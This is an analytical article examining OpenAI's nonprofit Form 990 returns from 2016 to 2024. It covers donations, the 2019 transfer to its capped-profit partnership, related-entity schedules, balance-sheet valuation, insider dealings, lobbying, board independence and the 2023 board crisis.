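The 2022 and 2023 returns can both be correct. The five-year window moved forward, dropping the $49.9 million received in 2018 and adding the money from 2023. If the large private donors made their gifts in 2018, there would be nothing to subtract in the 2023 return. In that case, the $33.6 million received in 2019 must have come either from donors exempt from the limit or from at least 41 private donors.

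The innocent explanation is that the money came from public charities. Gifts from government bodies and publicly supported organizations are exempt from the 2% limit, so they normally count in full as public support. This includes most grants from donor-advised funds, because the sponsors are usually public charities. If a wealthy person gives $5 million through such a fund, the recipient can generally count all of it. Giving this way can therefore keep the gift off line 5, and it also hides the donor from reporters.

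### Where the 2023 money may have come from

If OpenAI completed its 2023 return correctly, the $5,023,159 it reported in contributions was almost all cash and apparently did not come from the government or from OpenAI's own companies. OpenAI entered the whole amount as "all other contributions" and left the lines for government grants and for contributions from related organizations blank. On Schedule R, it answered "No" to whether any related organization had made it a gift, grant or capital contribution. OpenAI also answered "No" to whether it had received more than $25,000 in non-cash gifts.

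The return also makes a large group of private donors unlikely. It would have taken at least 29 donors to give $5,023,159 without any of them exceeding the limit in the 2024 calculation. OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses for 2023, and it received less than $5,000 in contributions in each of 2022 and 2024. The money seems more likely to have come from one gift of about $5 million, or a few large ones, plus some small donations.

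Schedule B does not settle the matter, because the only contributor line marked "RESTRICTED" in the public copy may be a standard redaction that does not reflect the number of donors. In the 2023 Schedule A, the columns headed 2018 to 2022 mistakenly contain the amounts for 2019 to 2023. The error does not affect the totals and may be a software fault, but it is a reason not to assume that someone checked the page carefully.

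A grant from a public charity best explains both the size of the 2023 contributions and the zero on line 5, though line 5 could be wrong. The IRS can check because it receives the donors' names. Outsiders could repeat TechCrunch's method by searching other charities' returns for grants to OpenAI's tax number, 81-0861541. If the donor was the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, a match would support OpenAI's calculation but would not identify the person behind the gift.

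## The move into for-profit subsidiaries and how the returns show it

In 2019 OpenAI moved its research out of the charity and into OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could raise money from investors and give employees a share of future profits. The charity's spending fell by 94% in a year, from $51.5 million to $3.3 million. In its 2020 return, OpenAI named the partnership and confirmed that the charity had contributed assets to it, but did not report the value of those assets or of what the charity received in exchange.

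### How the charity controlled the partnership

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the profits but have little say in management. At OpenAI LP, the general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the charity wholly owned. The limited partners were investors and employees.

When OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, it wrote that the charity's board controlled the partnership, whose "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the charity's mission.

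### The charity's accounts from 2016 to 2024

The table uses the totals in ProPublica's listing.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year-end | Liabilities at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 | $2,662,055 | $92,657 |
| 2017 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 | $10,488,224 | $3,358,389 |
| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | $25,926,281 | $23,753,896 |
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 | $31,040,138 | $267,941 |
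| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 | $21,376,567 | $113,129 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $1,389,564 | $19,976,363 | $90,761 |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,294,149 | $18,795,584 | $159,646 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $2,866,846 | $22,678,253 | $1,545,913 |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $7,775,308 | $14,665,036 | $616,733 |

Before the move, the charity was a fast-growing laboratory with small financial reserves. At the end of 2018, its liabilities equaled 92% of its assets, a higher ratio than at 90% of similar nonprofits, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a profile based on the 2018 return.

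The rise in donations in 2018 was partly a matter of timing. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for that year explains that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The charity counted the money in 2018 on its return but in 2017 in its financial statements. Counting it in 2017 raises that year's contributions from $33.2 million to $53.2 million and lowers the 2018 figure from $49.9 million to $29.9 million. On that basis, donations fell by 44% in the year before OpenAI announced the partnership, rather than rising by half as the returns show.

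After the move, the charity funded most of its spending with money it already had. From 2020 to 2024 it took in $9.6 million and spent $26.3 million. Its *Form 990* for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, shows revenue of $44,485, of which 96% was investment income.

OpenAI's returns show that the nonprofit changed from a laboratory into a small grantmaker. About 80% of its spending from 2020 to 2024 went on grants. The largest was $10 million in 2020 to UBI Charitable, a basic income charity. For 2024 OpenAI listed 22 grants worth $7.6 million, including about $4.9 million for "Superalignment", its name for research on how people can control AI systems smarter than they are. Most of these grants went to universities.

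### What the charity gave to OpenAI LP

The 2019 totals limit how OpenAI can have recorded the transfer. The charity's net assets (assets minus liabilities) rose from $2,172,385 to $30,772,197, an increase exactly equal to the year's surplus of $28,599,812. If the charity had deducted the value of the transferred assets directly from its net assets, the increase and the surplus would differ, unless another adjustment canceled the deduction. The charity's grants for the year totaled only $150,000, so it also did not record the transfer as a large grant.

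The charity therefore either recorded no loss on the transfer or included the loss in the year's ordinary revenue and expenses. If it included one, the loss may be in the −$2,647,271 entered as "other revenue". That figure could be a loss on assets the charity handed over or its share of the partnership's early losses, but the totals do not show which.

The charity's liabilities also fell by $23.5 million in 2019. At least three explanations fit the arithmetic:

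- The charity paid off its debts in cash.
- OpenAI LP took over the debts, along with assets of about the same book value.
- A lender or donor turned an advance into a gift, which the charity then counted in its $33.6 million of contributions for the year.

If OpenAI LP took over the debts, the transfer could have barely changed the charity's net worth on paper, whatever the assets' market value.

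On Schedule O of its 2020 return, OpenAI wrote that the charity "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP (the Partnership), its controlled affiliate", but it gave no date, value or list of the assets. On Schedule R, it answered "No" to whether the charity had made a gift, grant or capital contribution to a related organization during the year. The two statements are compatible if the charity completed its contribution in 2019.

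OpenAI disclosed slightly more in its 2020 filing with California. It reported that the charity had contributed both tangible and intangible assets, and that the charity's officers and a minority of its directors held interests in the partnership. On its annual form for charities, California asks about financial transactions with any entity in which an officer or director has a financial interest. Schedule L, the federal equivalent, covers such entities only above certain ownership levels, which may be why the disclosure appears in the state filing.

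The California disclosure is hard to reconcile with Schedule J of the federal return for the same year. OpenAI answered "No" on that schedule when asked whether anyone listed in Part VII took part in an equity-based pay arrangement at the charity or a related organization. Both answers could be true if the officers had bought their interests as investors. But Greg Brockman, who was an officer and director in 2020, testified in 2026 that he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI. If he already held part of his stake in 2020, OpenAI's answer on Schedule J was probably wrong.

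### Achievements without their costs

In Part III of Form 990, a charity describes its main programs and reports what it spent on them. OpenAI has used this space to describe the work of its companies, while the figures beside the text cover only the charity.

In its 2020 return, OpenAI listed GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, among the charity's achievements through its control of OpenAI LP. The charity reported $10.9 million of program spending, but all except $614,861 was grants. Its cloud computing expense was $51,337, exactly the value of the computing services a donor had provided. The partnership evidently paid for the computing behind its large models, and none of that cost appears in the return.

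The gap between the work OpenAI described in its return and the charity's own program spending was wider in 2024. OpenAI described the video generator Sora, the o1-mini reasoning model and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, while the charity spent $61,733 on programs, excluding grants.

The charity's own spending figures may be understated because OpenAI LP reimbursed it for some costs. On the 2020 Schedule R, OpenAI reported $3,195,448 for facilities shared with the partnership, $691,685 for shared staff, and a reimbursement from the partnership equal to their sum, $3,887,133. The charity did not include this money in its revenue, which consisted entirely of donations, rent, interest and an asset sale, so it probably subtracted the reimbursement from its expenses. The same practice could explain the negative salary figure for 2019, and would mean that spending fell somewhat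 less steeply that year than the totals indicate.

The 2021 figures are less clear. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for that year, gives $3,593,788 for shared facilities, more than twice the charity's total spending, but only $228,827 for reimbursements. The schedule does not show which side provided the facilities. If the charity paid for all of them, it must have recorded much of the cost elsewhere or recovered it in a way the schedule does not show.

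### The 2024 Schedule R

Schedule R for 2020 and 2021 named only three companies: OpenAI GP LLC, OpenAI LP and OpenAI LLC, which pays tax as a corporation. By 2024 the list had grown to 13:

- **Disregarded entity:** OpenAI GP LLC.
- **Partnerships:** OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC and Aestas LLC.
- **US corporations:** OpenAI LLC, OAI Corporation and OpenAI International Inc.
- **Foreign corporations:** subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada.

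OpenAI LP is missing from the 2024 list, and OpenAI did not explain its absence. The LP's successor may be the unnamed single-owner limited liability company in the entry "OpenAI Global LLC & Disregarded SMLLC". If so, a reader could not identify it from the schedule. OpenAI also listed OpenAI LLC's legal home as Delaware in the earlier schedules but as California in 2024, although the tax number is the same.

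The schedule is clearest about the chain of control. The charity controls OpenAI GP LLC, which directly controls all three partnerships and OpenAI LLC. OpenAI Holdings LLC controls OAI Corporation, and OpenAI LLC controls the other seven corporations.

It is much weaker on the charity's economic interest. For each partnership, OpenAI filled in the columns as follows:

| Column | Entry | Assessment |
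|---|---|---|
| Direct controlling entity | OpenAI GP LLC | Complete |
| Main type of income | Blank | Unclear without any allocated income |
| Charity's share of income | Blank | Consistent with no allocation, though a zero would be clearer |
| Charity's share of year-end assets | Blank | Correct only if the share was zero |
| Disproportionate allocations | "No" | Hard to reconcile with the capped-profit structure |
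| General or managing partner | "Yes" | Complete |
| Percentage ownership | Blank | Apparently incomplete |

OpenAI stated in a note that the charity had received "a small investment interest in the capped-profit entities" for its initial contribution of assets. The charity also had a right to all profits distributed above the caps on investors and employees. OpenAI added that the partnerships had not allocated the charity any income or loss in 2024. The schedules for 2020 and 2021 contain no such note.

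The note justifies reporting zero income but not leaving the ownership column blank, because even a small interest is a percentage above zero. The "No" on disproportionate allocations is also odd, because a partner with a small investment and a claim on everything above the caps has rights out of proportion to what it put in.

OpenAI also left blank the income and assets of OpenAI GP LLC, as well as the charity's share of income, assets and ownership for all nine corporations. The amounts may have been zero or tiny, but a reader cannot tell whether a blank means zero or an amount that OpenAI did not calculate.

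For 2024, OpenAI also left blank the table in Part V of Schedule R for the amounts of transactions with related organizations, though this omission is easier to explain. OpenAI confirmed that related organizations provided services to the charity, shared facilities with it and reimbursed some of its expenses. But the checklist in Part IV of Form 990 requires a charity to complete the table only for certain transactions, mainly those with a "controlled entity" as section 512(b)(13) of the tax code defines it. That definition requires ownership of more than half of the entity, so being managing partner is not enough. OpenAI reported no such entities in 2020 either, yet it gave amounts that year. It therefore seems to have disclosed more in 2020 than the checklist required, and to have stopped doing so by 2024.

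On its return for 2024, OpenAI answered "No" to whether the charity shared paid employees with a related organization. That answer looks wrong, because Part VII of the same return lists Chris Clark, the secretary and treasurer, as working for and paid by both the charity and related organizations.

### How the balance sheet can show no investment

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported total assets of $14,665,036, consisting of $14,088,973 in cash, $233,142 in intangible assets and $342,921 in other assets. It entered zero on all three lines for investments, although it held an interest in one of the world's most valuable private companies and a claim on that company's profits above the caps.

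A charity's Form 990 can list a stake in a for-profit subsidiary at less than its market value. The form lets the charity report an investment in a private company either at cost or at year-end market value. If it uses cost, the entry depends on the recorded value of the assets it gave up, and later gains don't change it. US accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense when it happens, so the software and know-how an organization develops usually add little to its balance sheet. OpenAI spent $91.5 million from 2016 to 2018, and most of what its researchers created would have had no recorded value.

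Tax law leads to a similar result. Under section 721 of the Internal Revenue Code, a partner who contributes property to a partnership in exchange for an interest normally has no taxable gain or loss. The partner's cost for tax purposes carries over from the property to the interest, so if it was zero for the property, it is also zero for the interest.

An asset's recorded cost can be far from its market value, as a small transaction from 2020 shows. According to OpenAI's return for that year, the charity sold assets to OpenAI LP for $208,690, which it described as their fair market value. It listed no cost for them, so the entire price was a gain. If the charity had exchanged the same assets for an interest in the partnership, it could have recorded that interest at zero.

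The charity's claim on profits above the caps is even easier to leave off a balance sheet. If an investor put in $10 million and could receive at most 100 times that amount, the charity would receive nothing from this claim until the investor had been paid $1 billion. If the company were liquidated at the start, the claim would be worth nothing, like the profits interests that OpenAI gave its executives. The claim could still have a high market value if the company had a realistic chance of exceeding the caps.

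A zero could be correct under these rules. The California filing mentions tangible assets, which normally have a recorded cost. The investment would have started at zero only if that cost was negligible or the partnership took over debts that offset it. Later losses could also have reduced the investment to zero. OpenAI published no calculation that would let a reader determine which of these explanations, if any, is right.

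Form 990 covers only the charity, so consolidated financial statements, which combine a parent with the companies it controls, would help. US accounting rules generally require such a parent to prepare them. For 2020, OpenAI reported that the charity was included in consolidated, audited statements. For 2024, it answered "No" to the questions about separate and consolidated audited statements, and reported only that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the charity's accounts.

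### Deals with companies linked to insiders

OpenAI's single-entity reporting also limits what Schedule L can reveal about deals with insiders. The filer must state in Part IV of the form whether "the organization", meaning the filer itself, was a party to a transaction with an insider, an insider's family member or a company in which insiders held more than 35%. If OpenAI Global LLC signed a contract with a company in which Sam Altman had invested, the charity would not be a party to it.

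In May 2024, OpenAI announced a deal to use content from the social media company Reddit in its products. Altman owned less than 10% of Reddit. The charity could correctly leave the deal off Schedule L for two separate reasons: one of its subsidiaries was the party to the deal, and Altman's stake was far below the 35% threshold.

The joint venture rule in the IRS's instructions does not close this gap. Under it, a joint venture itself counts as a business transaction if the charity and an insider each hold more than 10% of its profits or capital. The rule could therefore apply to an OpenAI partnership in which an executive held a large stake, but it would reveal only the shared ownership, not the partnership's contracts with other companies.

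The rule probably did not apply to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI described the charity's investment interest as small, and Brockman's stake was about 3.5% in May 2026, after the recapitalization. This is less certain because the charity also had a right to profits above the caps, which may count toward the 10%. To check, a reader would need the percentage that OpenAI left blank on Schedule R.

ProPublica's listing marks OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 returns as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, but none of the later ones. This change does not show that insiders stopped having conflicts, because by 2019 most of the business had moved to companies whose deals Schedule L does not normally cover. The "No" answers for 2020 and 2024 are reasonable evidence about the charity's own transactions but almost none about the rest of OpenAI.

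### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund that OpenAI launched in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the fund, which press reports brought to wide attention in February 2024. A Securities and Exchange Commission filing dated March 29, 2024 showed that he no longer owned or controlled it. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, took over control. OpenAI said Altman's ownership had been temporary and gave him no financial benefit.

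Schedule R does not list the fund for 2021, when Altman owned it, or for 2024, when he gave it up. The omission is consistent with the form's test of control over a partnership. If Altman personally owned the entity that managed the fund, and outside investors held most of the economic interest, the charity was neither a managing partner nor the majority owner.

The fund carried OpenAI's name but belonged to its chief executive. That ownership was what most concerned critics, and it also kept the fund off Schedule R of the charity's return, where a fund managed by an OpenAI subsidiary would have belonged. Schedule R lists entities that meet a legal test, so it can omit entities that share the charity's name and leader.

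### Lobbying

On its return for 2024, OpenAI answered "Yes" to a question about whether the charity had lobbied or had a "section 501(h) election" in effect. The election lets a charity replace a vague legal limit on lobbying with a fixed one based on its spending. On Schedule C, which covers political activity, OpenAI left the lobbying amounts blank for 2024 and the three previous years, and it entered zero for lobbying fees among the charity's expenses. The "Yes" therefore appears to refer to the election, not to lobbying.

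The charity could have spent up to $538,765 on lobbying in 2024 without paying a special tax. That limit rose and fell with the charity's own budget, regardless of the size of OpenAI's business.

Meanwhile OpenAI's for-profit company increased its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to the disclosures that companies file separately with Congress. Neither amount belongs on the charity's Schedule C, because a taxable company's lobbying on its own behalf is not the charity's expense. The blank lines on that schedule are therefore not evidence that OpenAI stayed out of politics.

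Lobbying remained a concern for critics after the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, welcomed a new requirement to put the mission first in safety and security decisions. But it regretted that the requirement did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

### A charity without its assets, or a charity in control

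Critics see the transfer as the moment when a charity lost its substance to a business. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that the charity might be acting under the "effective control" of its for-profit affiliate. It asked the attorney general to investigate and, if appropriate, seek to dissolve the charity and put its assets to charitable use elsewhere.

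The returns support part of this view. By the end of 2019 the charity's buildings and equipment had a book value of only $159,048, and it employed almost no researchers after 2021. On Schedule R for 2020, 2021 and 2024, OpenAI reported no dividends, gifts or capital contributions from its companies to the charity, which drew down its savings while the business grew much larger.

The charity still had money after the transfer. Its returns show $28.8 million in cash and savings at the end of 2019, and net assets 14 times those of a year earlier. It mainly gave up its staff, its research and the opportunity to profit directly from them. The accounts had never included a value for most of this, so they cannot show how much the charity lost.

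OpenAI says the charity exchanged direct ownership for control and a claim on future profits. Its *Our structure* maintains that the nonprofit "has always" governed and controlled the for-profit. The operating agreement supported this on paper. Not For Private Gain quoted the agreement's provision that the company's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and criticized OpenAI for not promising the same in its restructuring proposals.

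Schedule R is good evidence of formal control because it traces an unbroken chain from the charity to its companies. It provides little evidence of whether directors could use that control against the wishes of investors and staff, which Public Citizen disputed. That evidence would have to come from board decisions and the agreements.

Whether the charity got a fair exchange depends mainly on the value of its claim on profits above the caps, and the returns through 2024 do not state that value. OpenAI replaced the claim with ordinary equity in the recapitalization, and the charity's 2025 return reports $167 billion in assets. The zero on the earlier balance sheets was therefore a very poor guide to what the charity owned. The later figure does not prove that the 2019 terms were fair, since the charity might have kept a larger share under different terms.

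In 2025, documents other than the returns also addressed who would control the business. In a May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a "significant shareholder" in the new public benefit corporation. In October, the California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI that included the nonprofit's continued control, which gave the state a written commitment to enforce.

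## Answers about the board, conflicts of interest and joint ventures

OpenAI's nonprofit reports in Part VI of Form 990 how many directors it has, how many of them are independent and which governance policies it follows. Some answers improved between 2020 and 2024. The share of independent directors rose from half to eight out of nine, and OpenAI adopted a whistleblower policy. But several answers conflict with explanations in the same return or with other years' returns. The returns show little about the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and his reinstatement, beyond a list of dates and one small salary.

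### The answers compared

| Question | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting directors at year-end | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Independent directors | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Family or business relationships among insiders | No | None described | No | No |
| Significant changes to governing documents | No | None described | No | Yes |
| Members who elect directors | No | None described | Yes | Yes |
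| Conflict-of-interest policy | Yes | Monitoring described | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower policy | No | Not yet adopted | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review of the chief executive's pay | Yes | Committee described | No | Yes |
| Independent review of other officers' pay | Yes | Committee described | No | No |
| Written joint-venture policy | No | None exists | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 entries below the first two rows come from Schedule O, where a charity must explain any "Yes" answer about relationships, governing documents or members.

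An organization can keep answering "Yes" on Form 990 despite a real change in practice. For 2020 and 2023, OpenAI answered "Yes" to whether it "regularly and consistently" monitored and enforced its conflict-of-interest policy. It explained for 2020 that its chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions. For 2021 through 2023, it described the same routine, but with the secretary giving the reminder. A yearly reminder from a colleague is weak enforcement. Chris Clark held both posts in 2020 and remained secretary afterward, while working mostly for OpenAI's companies.

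The 2024 description is much stronger. OpenAI wrote that directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, confirm each year that they comply with the policy, and complete a disclosure form. The board's audit committee oversees the process. The return does not show what anyone disclosed or whether any director stepped aside from a vote.

For 2020 to 2022, OpenAI wrote that a committee of disinterested directors set executives' pay using data on comparable jobs. For 2023, it answered "No" to whether it used such a process for the chief executive and for other officers. For 2024, it changed its answer back to "Yes" only for the chief executive.

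In its 2020 Form 990, OpenAI answered "No" to whether every committee with authority to act for the board had documented its meetings and decisions at the time. It answered "Yes" to whether there was a record, made at the time, of how it had decided executives' pay, a process it attributed to a committee. These answers seem to conflict, but both could be right if the committee only made recommendations to the full board. Filers are supposed to explain a "No" to the first question, but OpenAI did not.

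### Testing the count of independent directors

Under the form's definition, directors are not independent if the charity or a related organization employed them, paid them more than $10,000 as contractors, or had a transaction with them or a family member and that transaction meets Schedule L's reporting tests. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* requires filers to use this definition even if state law or their own conflict policy defines independence differently.

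For 2024, OpenAI counted every board member as independent except Altman, whom a related organization paid as chief executive. The other eight each received between $53,494 and $143,702 from a related organization, well over the $10,000 limit. They still qualify because, as Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) explains, the limit excludes reasonable pay for serving on the board. Without that exception, the count would be zero. OpenAI did not state what the payments were for or why it considered them reasonable, so readers have to trust that the exception applies.

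Of the eight, Bret Taylor, the board chair, is the one whose independence is least certain. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the form's instructions were unclear about paid board officers who are not employees. The IRS told accountants that the answer depends on whether the person is the top management or financial official, or an officer under state law or the organization's own documents. If OpenAI's bylaws made the chair an officer, Taylor's $140,000 could disqualify him from counting as independent. OpenAI marked only Altman as both a director and an officer, which suggests that it did not regard Taylor as an officer.

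At the end of 2022, OpenAI's board had nine members, three of whom (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) worked for OpenAI. OpenAI counted the other six as independent, so it must have treated the unusual payments of $75,000 each to Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd that year as board fees.

In 2020 the same three executives sat on a board of eight, but OpenAI counted only four of the other five directors as independent. The exception was probably Zilis, the only outside director who was paid. The charity itself paid her $200,000 that year, and OpenAI apparently did not consider all of it reasonable pay for board service.

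### Independence in the wider sense

Critics usually define independence more broadly than the form does, as whether directors are free enough of the business to overrule it. Public Citizen raised this question when it asked California's attorney general to investigate who really controlled the charity. The form's definition leaves out several ties that matter to this question.

OpenAI, for example, counted Reid Hoffman as independent on its 2022 form, although he sat on the board of Microsoft, then the largest investor in OpenAI's business. This was correct under the form's rules. Microsoft was not a related organization, because neither it nor the charity controlled the other, and a seat on an investor's board is not a payment from OpenAI.

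The definition also covers only one year. Fidji Simo was one of the eight independent directors for 2024 and became a senior OpenAI executive in 2025. The 2024 count is still correct, but a director who may later work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

The form's definition of a conflict of interest also does not cover directors taking fees from the business they supervise, though a critic could reasonably see that as a conflict.

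The count of eight independent directors is more informative about deals with OpenAI's companies. Schedule L normally covers only the charity's own transactions, but the IRS also uses the schedule's tests to decide who is independent, and for that purpose the tests include transactions with related organizations. If a director's company had sold services to OpenAI Global LLC, the director could have lost independent status without the deal appearing on Schedule L. The count therefore implies that none of the eight had such a deal above the reporting thresholds. It does not rule out smaller deals, or deals with a company that a director runs but in which insiders hold 35% or less.

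### Which directors had a stake in the business

The 2022 return also shows that OpenAI was wrong to answer "No" about equity-based pay for 2020. In Schedule J for 2022, OpenAI disclosed that a related organization had been granting profits interests since 2019 and that nine of the people listed for 2020 had taken part.

OpenAI did not name the participants, but the numbers it reported follow a pattern. The table divides the people in ProPublica's listing of Part VII into groups and compares the size of each group with those numbers.

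| Year | People listed | Outside directors | Chief executives | Other staff | Reported participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Emmett Shear, the second chief executive in 2023, held the post for ten days. In all six years, the number of participants equals the number of listed staff other than the chief executives. The simplest explanation is that all of those staff held profits interests and that Altman and the outside directors did not. Other combinations could give the same totals, but they would have to do so in all six years.

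This is the best evidence in the returns for Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI, although it covers only profits interests. It also suggests that Brockman and Sutskever were the only directors with such a stake, which fits OpenAI's 2019 rule that only a minority of the board could hold one.

### "No" to business relationships

Part VI also asks whether any officer, director or key employee had a family or business relationship with another. Under the IRS instructions, two people have a business relationship in any of these cases:

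- One of them works for the other, or for an organization in which the other is a director, an officer or an owner of more than 35%.
- They did more than $10,000 of business with each other during the year, other than ordinary dealings on terms open to the public.
- Both are directors, officers or owners of more than 10% of the same business or investment entity.

Holding similar posts at another tax-exempt organization does not count, as the IRS clarified in its changes to the 2009 form.

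OpenAI answered "No" for 2020, 2023 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with its own staff lists. In 2024 Clark, an officer of the charity, worked 30 hours a week for related organizations, which paid him $166,484. Altman worked 35 hours a week for related organizations and ran the business. If Altman was an officer of the company that employed Clark, the two had a business relationship of the first kind, and OpenAI should have answered "Yes" and described it on Schedule O.

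The 2020 answer has the same problem on a larger scale. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Clark and the general counsel, David Lansky, each worked 30 hours a week for related organizations. OpenAI listed only two related organizations, OpenAI LP and OpenAI LLC. The "No" could be right only if none of the five was a director or officer of a company that employed another of them.

Anyone can see these working relationships in Part VII. If OpenAI still overlooked them, its "No" is poor evidence about less visible ties, such as two directors each owning more than 10% of the same startup. Readers have no list of directors' outside interests to check that answer against.

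### The joint-venture contradiction

According to The Himalayan Times, OpenAI told the IRS when it applied for tax exemption that it had no plans to enter joint ventures with for-profit entities. By 2020 its main activity was a partnership with investors. Part VI includes questions about such arrangements because tax law generally attributes a partnership's activities to its partners. A charity can endanger its exemption by letting a venture serve private investors.

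On line 16a, the charity reports whether it took part in a joint venture with a taxable entity. If it did, it reports on line 16b whether it followed "a written policy or procedure" that required it to evaluate the venture under federal tax law and take steps to safeguard its exempt status. The question is technical enough to have its own memorandum, *Joint Venture Policy* (Siemer and Michelson, 2013), in a series on the form's governance questions.

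OpenAI answered "No" to line 16b for 2020 and "Yes" for 2023 and 2024. In all three years, it wrote on Schedule O that it had no written joint-venture policy covering its partnership or, later, its for-profit subsidiaries. Each time it added that it "took extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status". OpenAI gave four for 2024:

1. The charity kept control of the subsidiaries so that they would further its exempt purposes.
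2. The subsidiaries' governing documents had to put those purposes ahead of maximizing profits for other participants.
3. The structure kept the subsidiaries' activities from flowing through to the charity.
4. Any contract with the charity had to be on arm's-length terms or terms more favorable to it.

The "Yes" can be defended in two ways. OpenAI may have regarded the written terms in its subsidiaries' documents as a "procedure", but those terms bind the subsidiaries, while the question is about a document that requires the charity to evaluate its ventures. Alternatively, the charity may have had a written policy for ventures with outsiders, since OpenAI stated in Schedule O only that it had none for its own subsidiaries. In that case, the "Yes" would refer to ventures that OpenAI did not mention, and the explanation in Schedule O would be about ventures that the policy did not cover.

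OpenAI gave a better answer in 2020, when it had much the same safeguards and no written policy. It answered "No" and described what it did instead. Carelessness or a generous reading seems likelier than an attempt to mislead, because the explanation openly contradicts the tick. OpenAI also had little to gain, since tax law does not require the policy and the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* page on sample policies lets each organization decide whether to adopt one.

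The third safeguard replaced an earlier one, and that change deserves more attention than the ticked box. For 2020, OpenAI wrote that it prevented the partnership from "engaging in activities that would jeopardize the organization's exemption". For 2022, it extended this to activities contrary to the charity's exempt purpose. For 2023 and 2024, it dropped that sentence and instead described a structure that kept the subsidiaries' activities separate from the charity for tax purposes.

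The old safeguard limited what the business could do, whereas the new one limits how far the business's activities affect the charity's tax position. OpenAI may have kept the old restriction without mentioning it. The second safeguard, priority for the charity's purposes, remained. A reader who compared only the ticked boxes would see that the charity had gained a written policy, but would miss that its description of its safeguards no longer included a direct restriction on the business.

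### What changed in the governing documents

For 2024, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether it had made significant changes to its governing documents. The only explanation it gave was that OpenAI Inc. became OpenAI Foundation on October 28, 2025, the day of the recapitalization.

The October 2025 name change belongs in the 2024 return because the question covers the period since the charity filed its previous return. Altman signed the 2023 return on November 13, 2024 and the 2024 return on November 17, 2025.

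A new name is not what the question is mainly for. The IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements* gives these examples of significant changes:

- the charity's exempt purposes or mission
- the number, composition, qualifications, authority or duties of its voting members
- the role of stockholders or members in governance
- the distribution of its assets if it dissolves
- the rules for amending its documents.

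The explanation may still be complete. The recapitalization mainly rearranged the companies below the charity, and this line does not cover changes to a subsidiary's documents. The charity could also have changed policies outside its charter and bylaws without having to report the changes here. But the 2024 return words the charity's mission differently from the previous year's return. If that wording came from an amended charter or bylaws, OpenAI should have described the amendment.

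A name change gives the public another way to check. Charities normally summarize their amendments without attaching them, but they must attach any amendment that changes the organization's name, according to *Info on IRS compliance when amending governing documents*, a blog post that repeats the IRS's instructions. The amendment that gave the OpenAI Foundation its name should therefore have gone to the IRS with the return, and it would show whether anything else changed at the same time.

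An earlier change is harder to explain. For 2020, OpenAI answered "No" to whether the charity had members, whether anyone outside the board could elect directors, and whether anyone outside the board had to approve its decisions. For 2023, it answered "Yes" to all three. It explained that the directors are the members, and that as members they elect the directors and approve amendments and "certain material transactions".

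If OpenAI had introduced members between those returns, it should have reported a significant change to its governing documents. It described none for 2022 and answered "No" for 2023. At least one answer is wrong unless OpenAI amended the bylaws in 2021 and reported the change for that year, or its advisers came to read the same bylaws differently.

The new answers describe a board that in practice chooses its own successors. Some nonprofits have a separate membership that can vote directors out, but OpenAI's members and directors were the same people, so the "Yes" does not mean that anyone else could hold the board to account.

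### The 2023 board crisis in the return

The board announced on November 17, 2023 that it had dismissed Altman as chief executive because he had not been consistently candid with it. Within two weeks, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dates on OpenAI's Schedule O for 2023 give this sequence:

| Date in 2023 | Change | Directors left |
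|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Hoffman leaves the board | 8 |
| February 25 | Zilis leaves | 7 |
| May 31 | Hurd leaves | 6 |
| November 19 | Altman and Brockman leave; Shear becomes chief executive | 4 |
| November 29 | Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner leave; Taylor and Lawrence Summers join; Altman returns as chief executive | 3 |

The list is useful for the months before the crisis, when the board was smaller than the count for the end of 2022. Three directors, none of them executives, left in early 2023, reducing the board from nine to six. The number needed for a majority fell from five to four, which was also the number of directors left once Altman and Brockman had gone.

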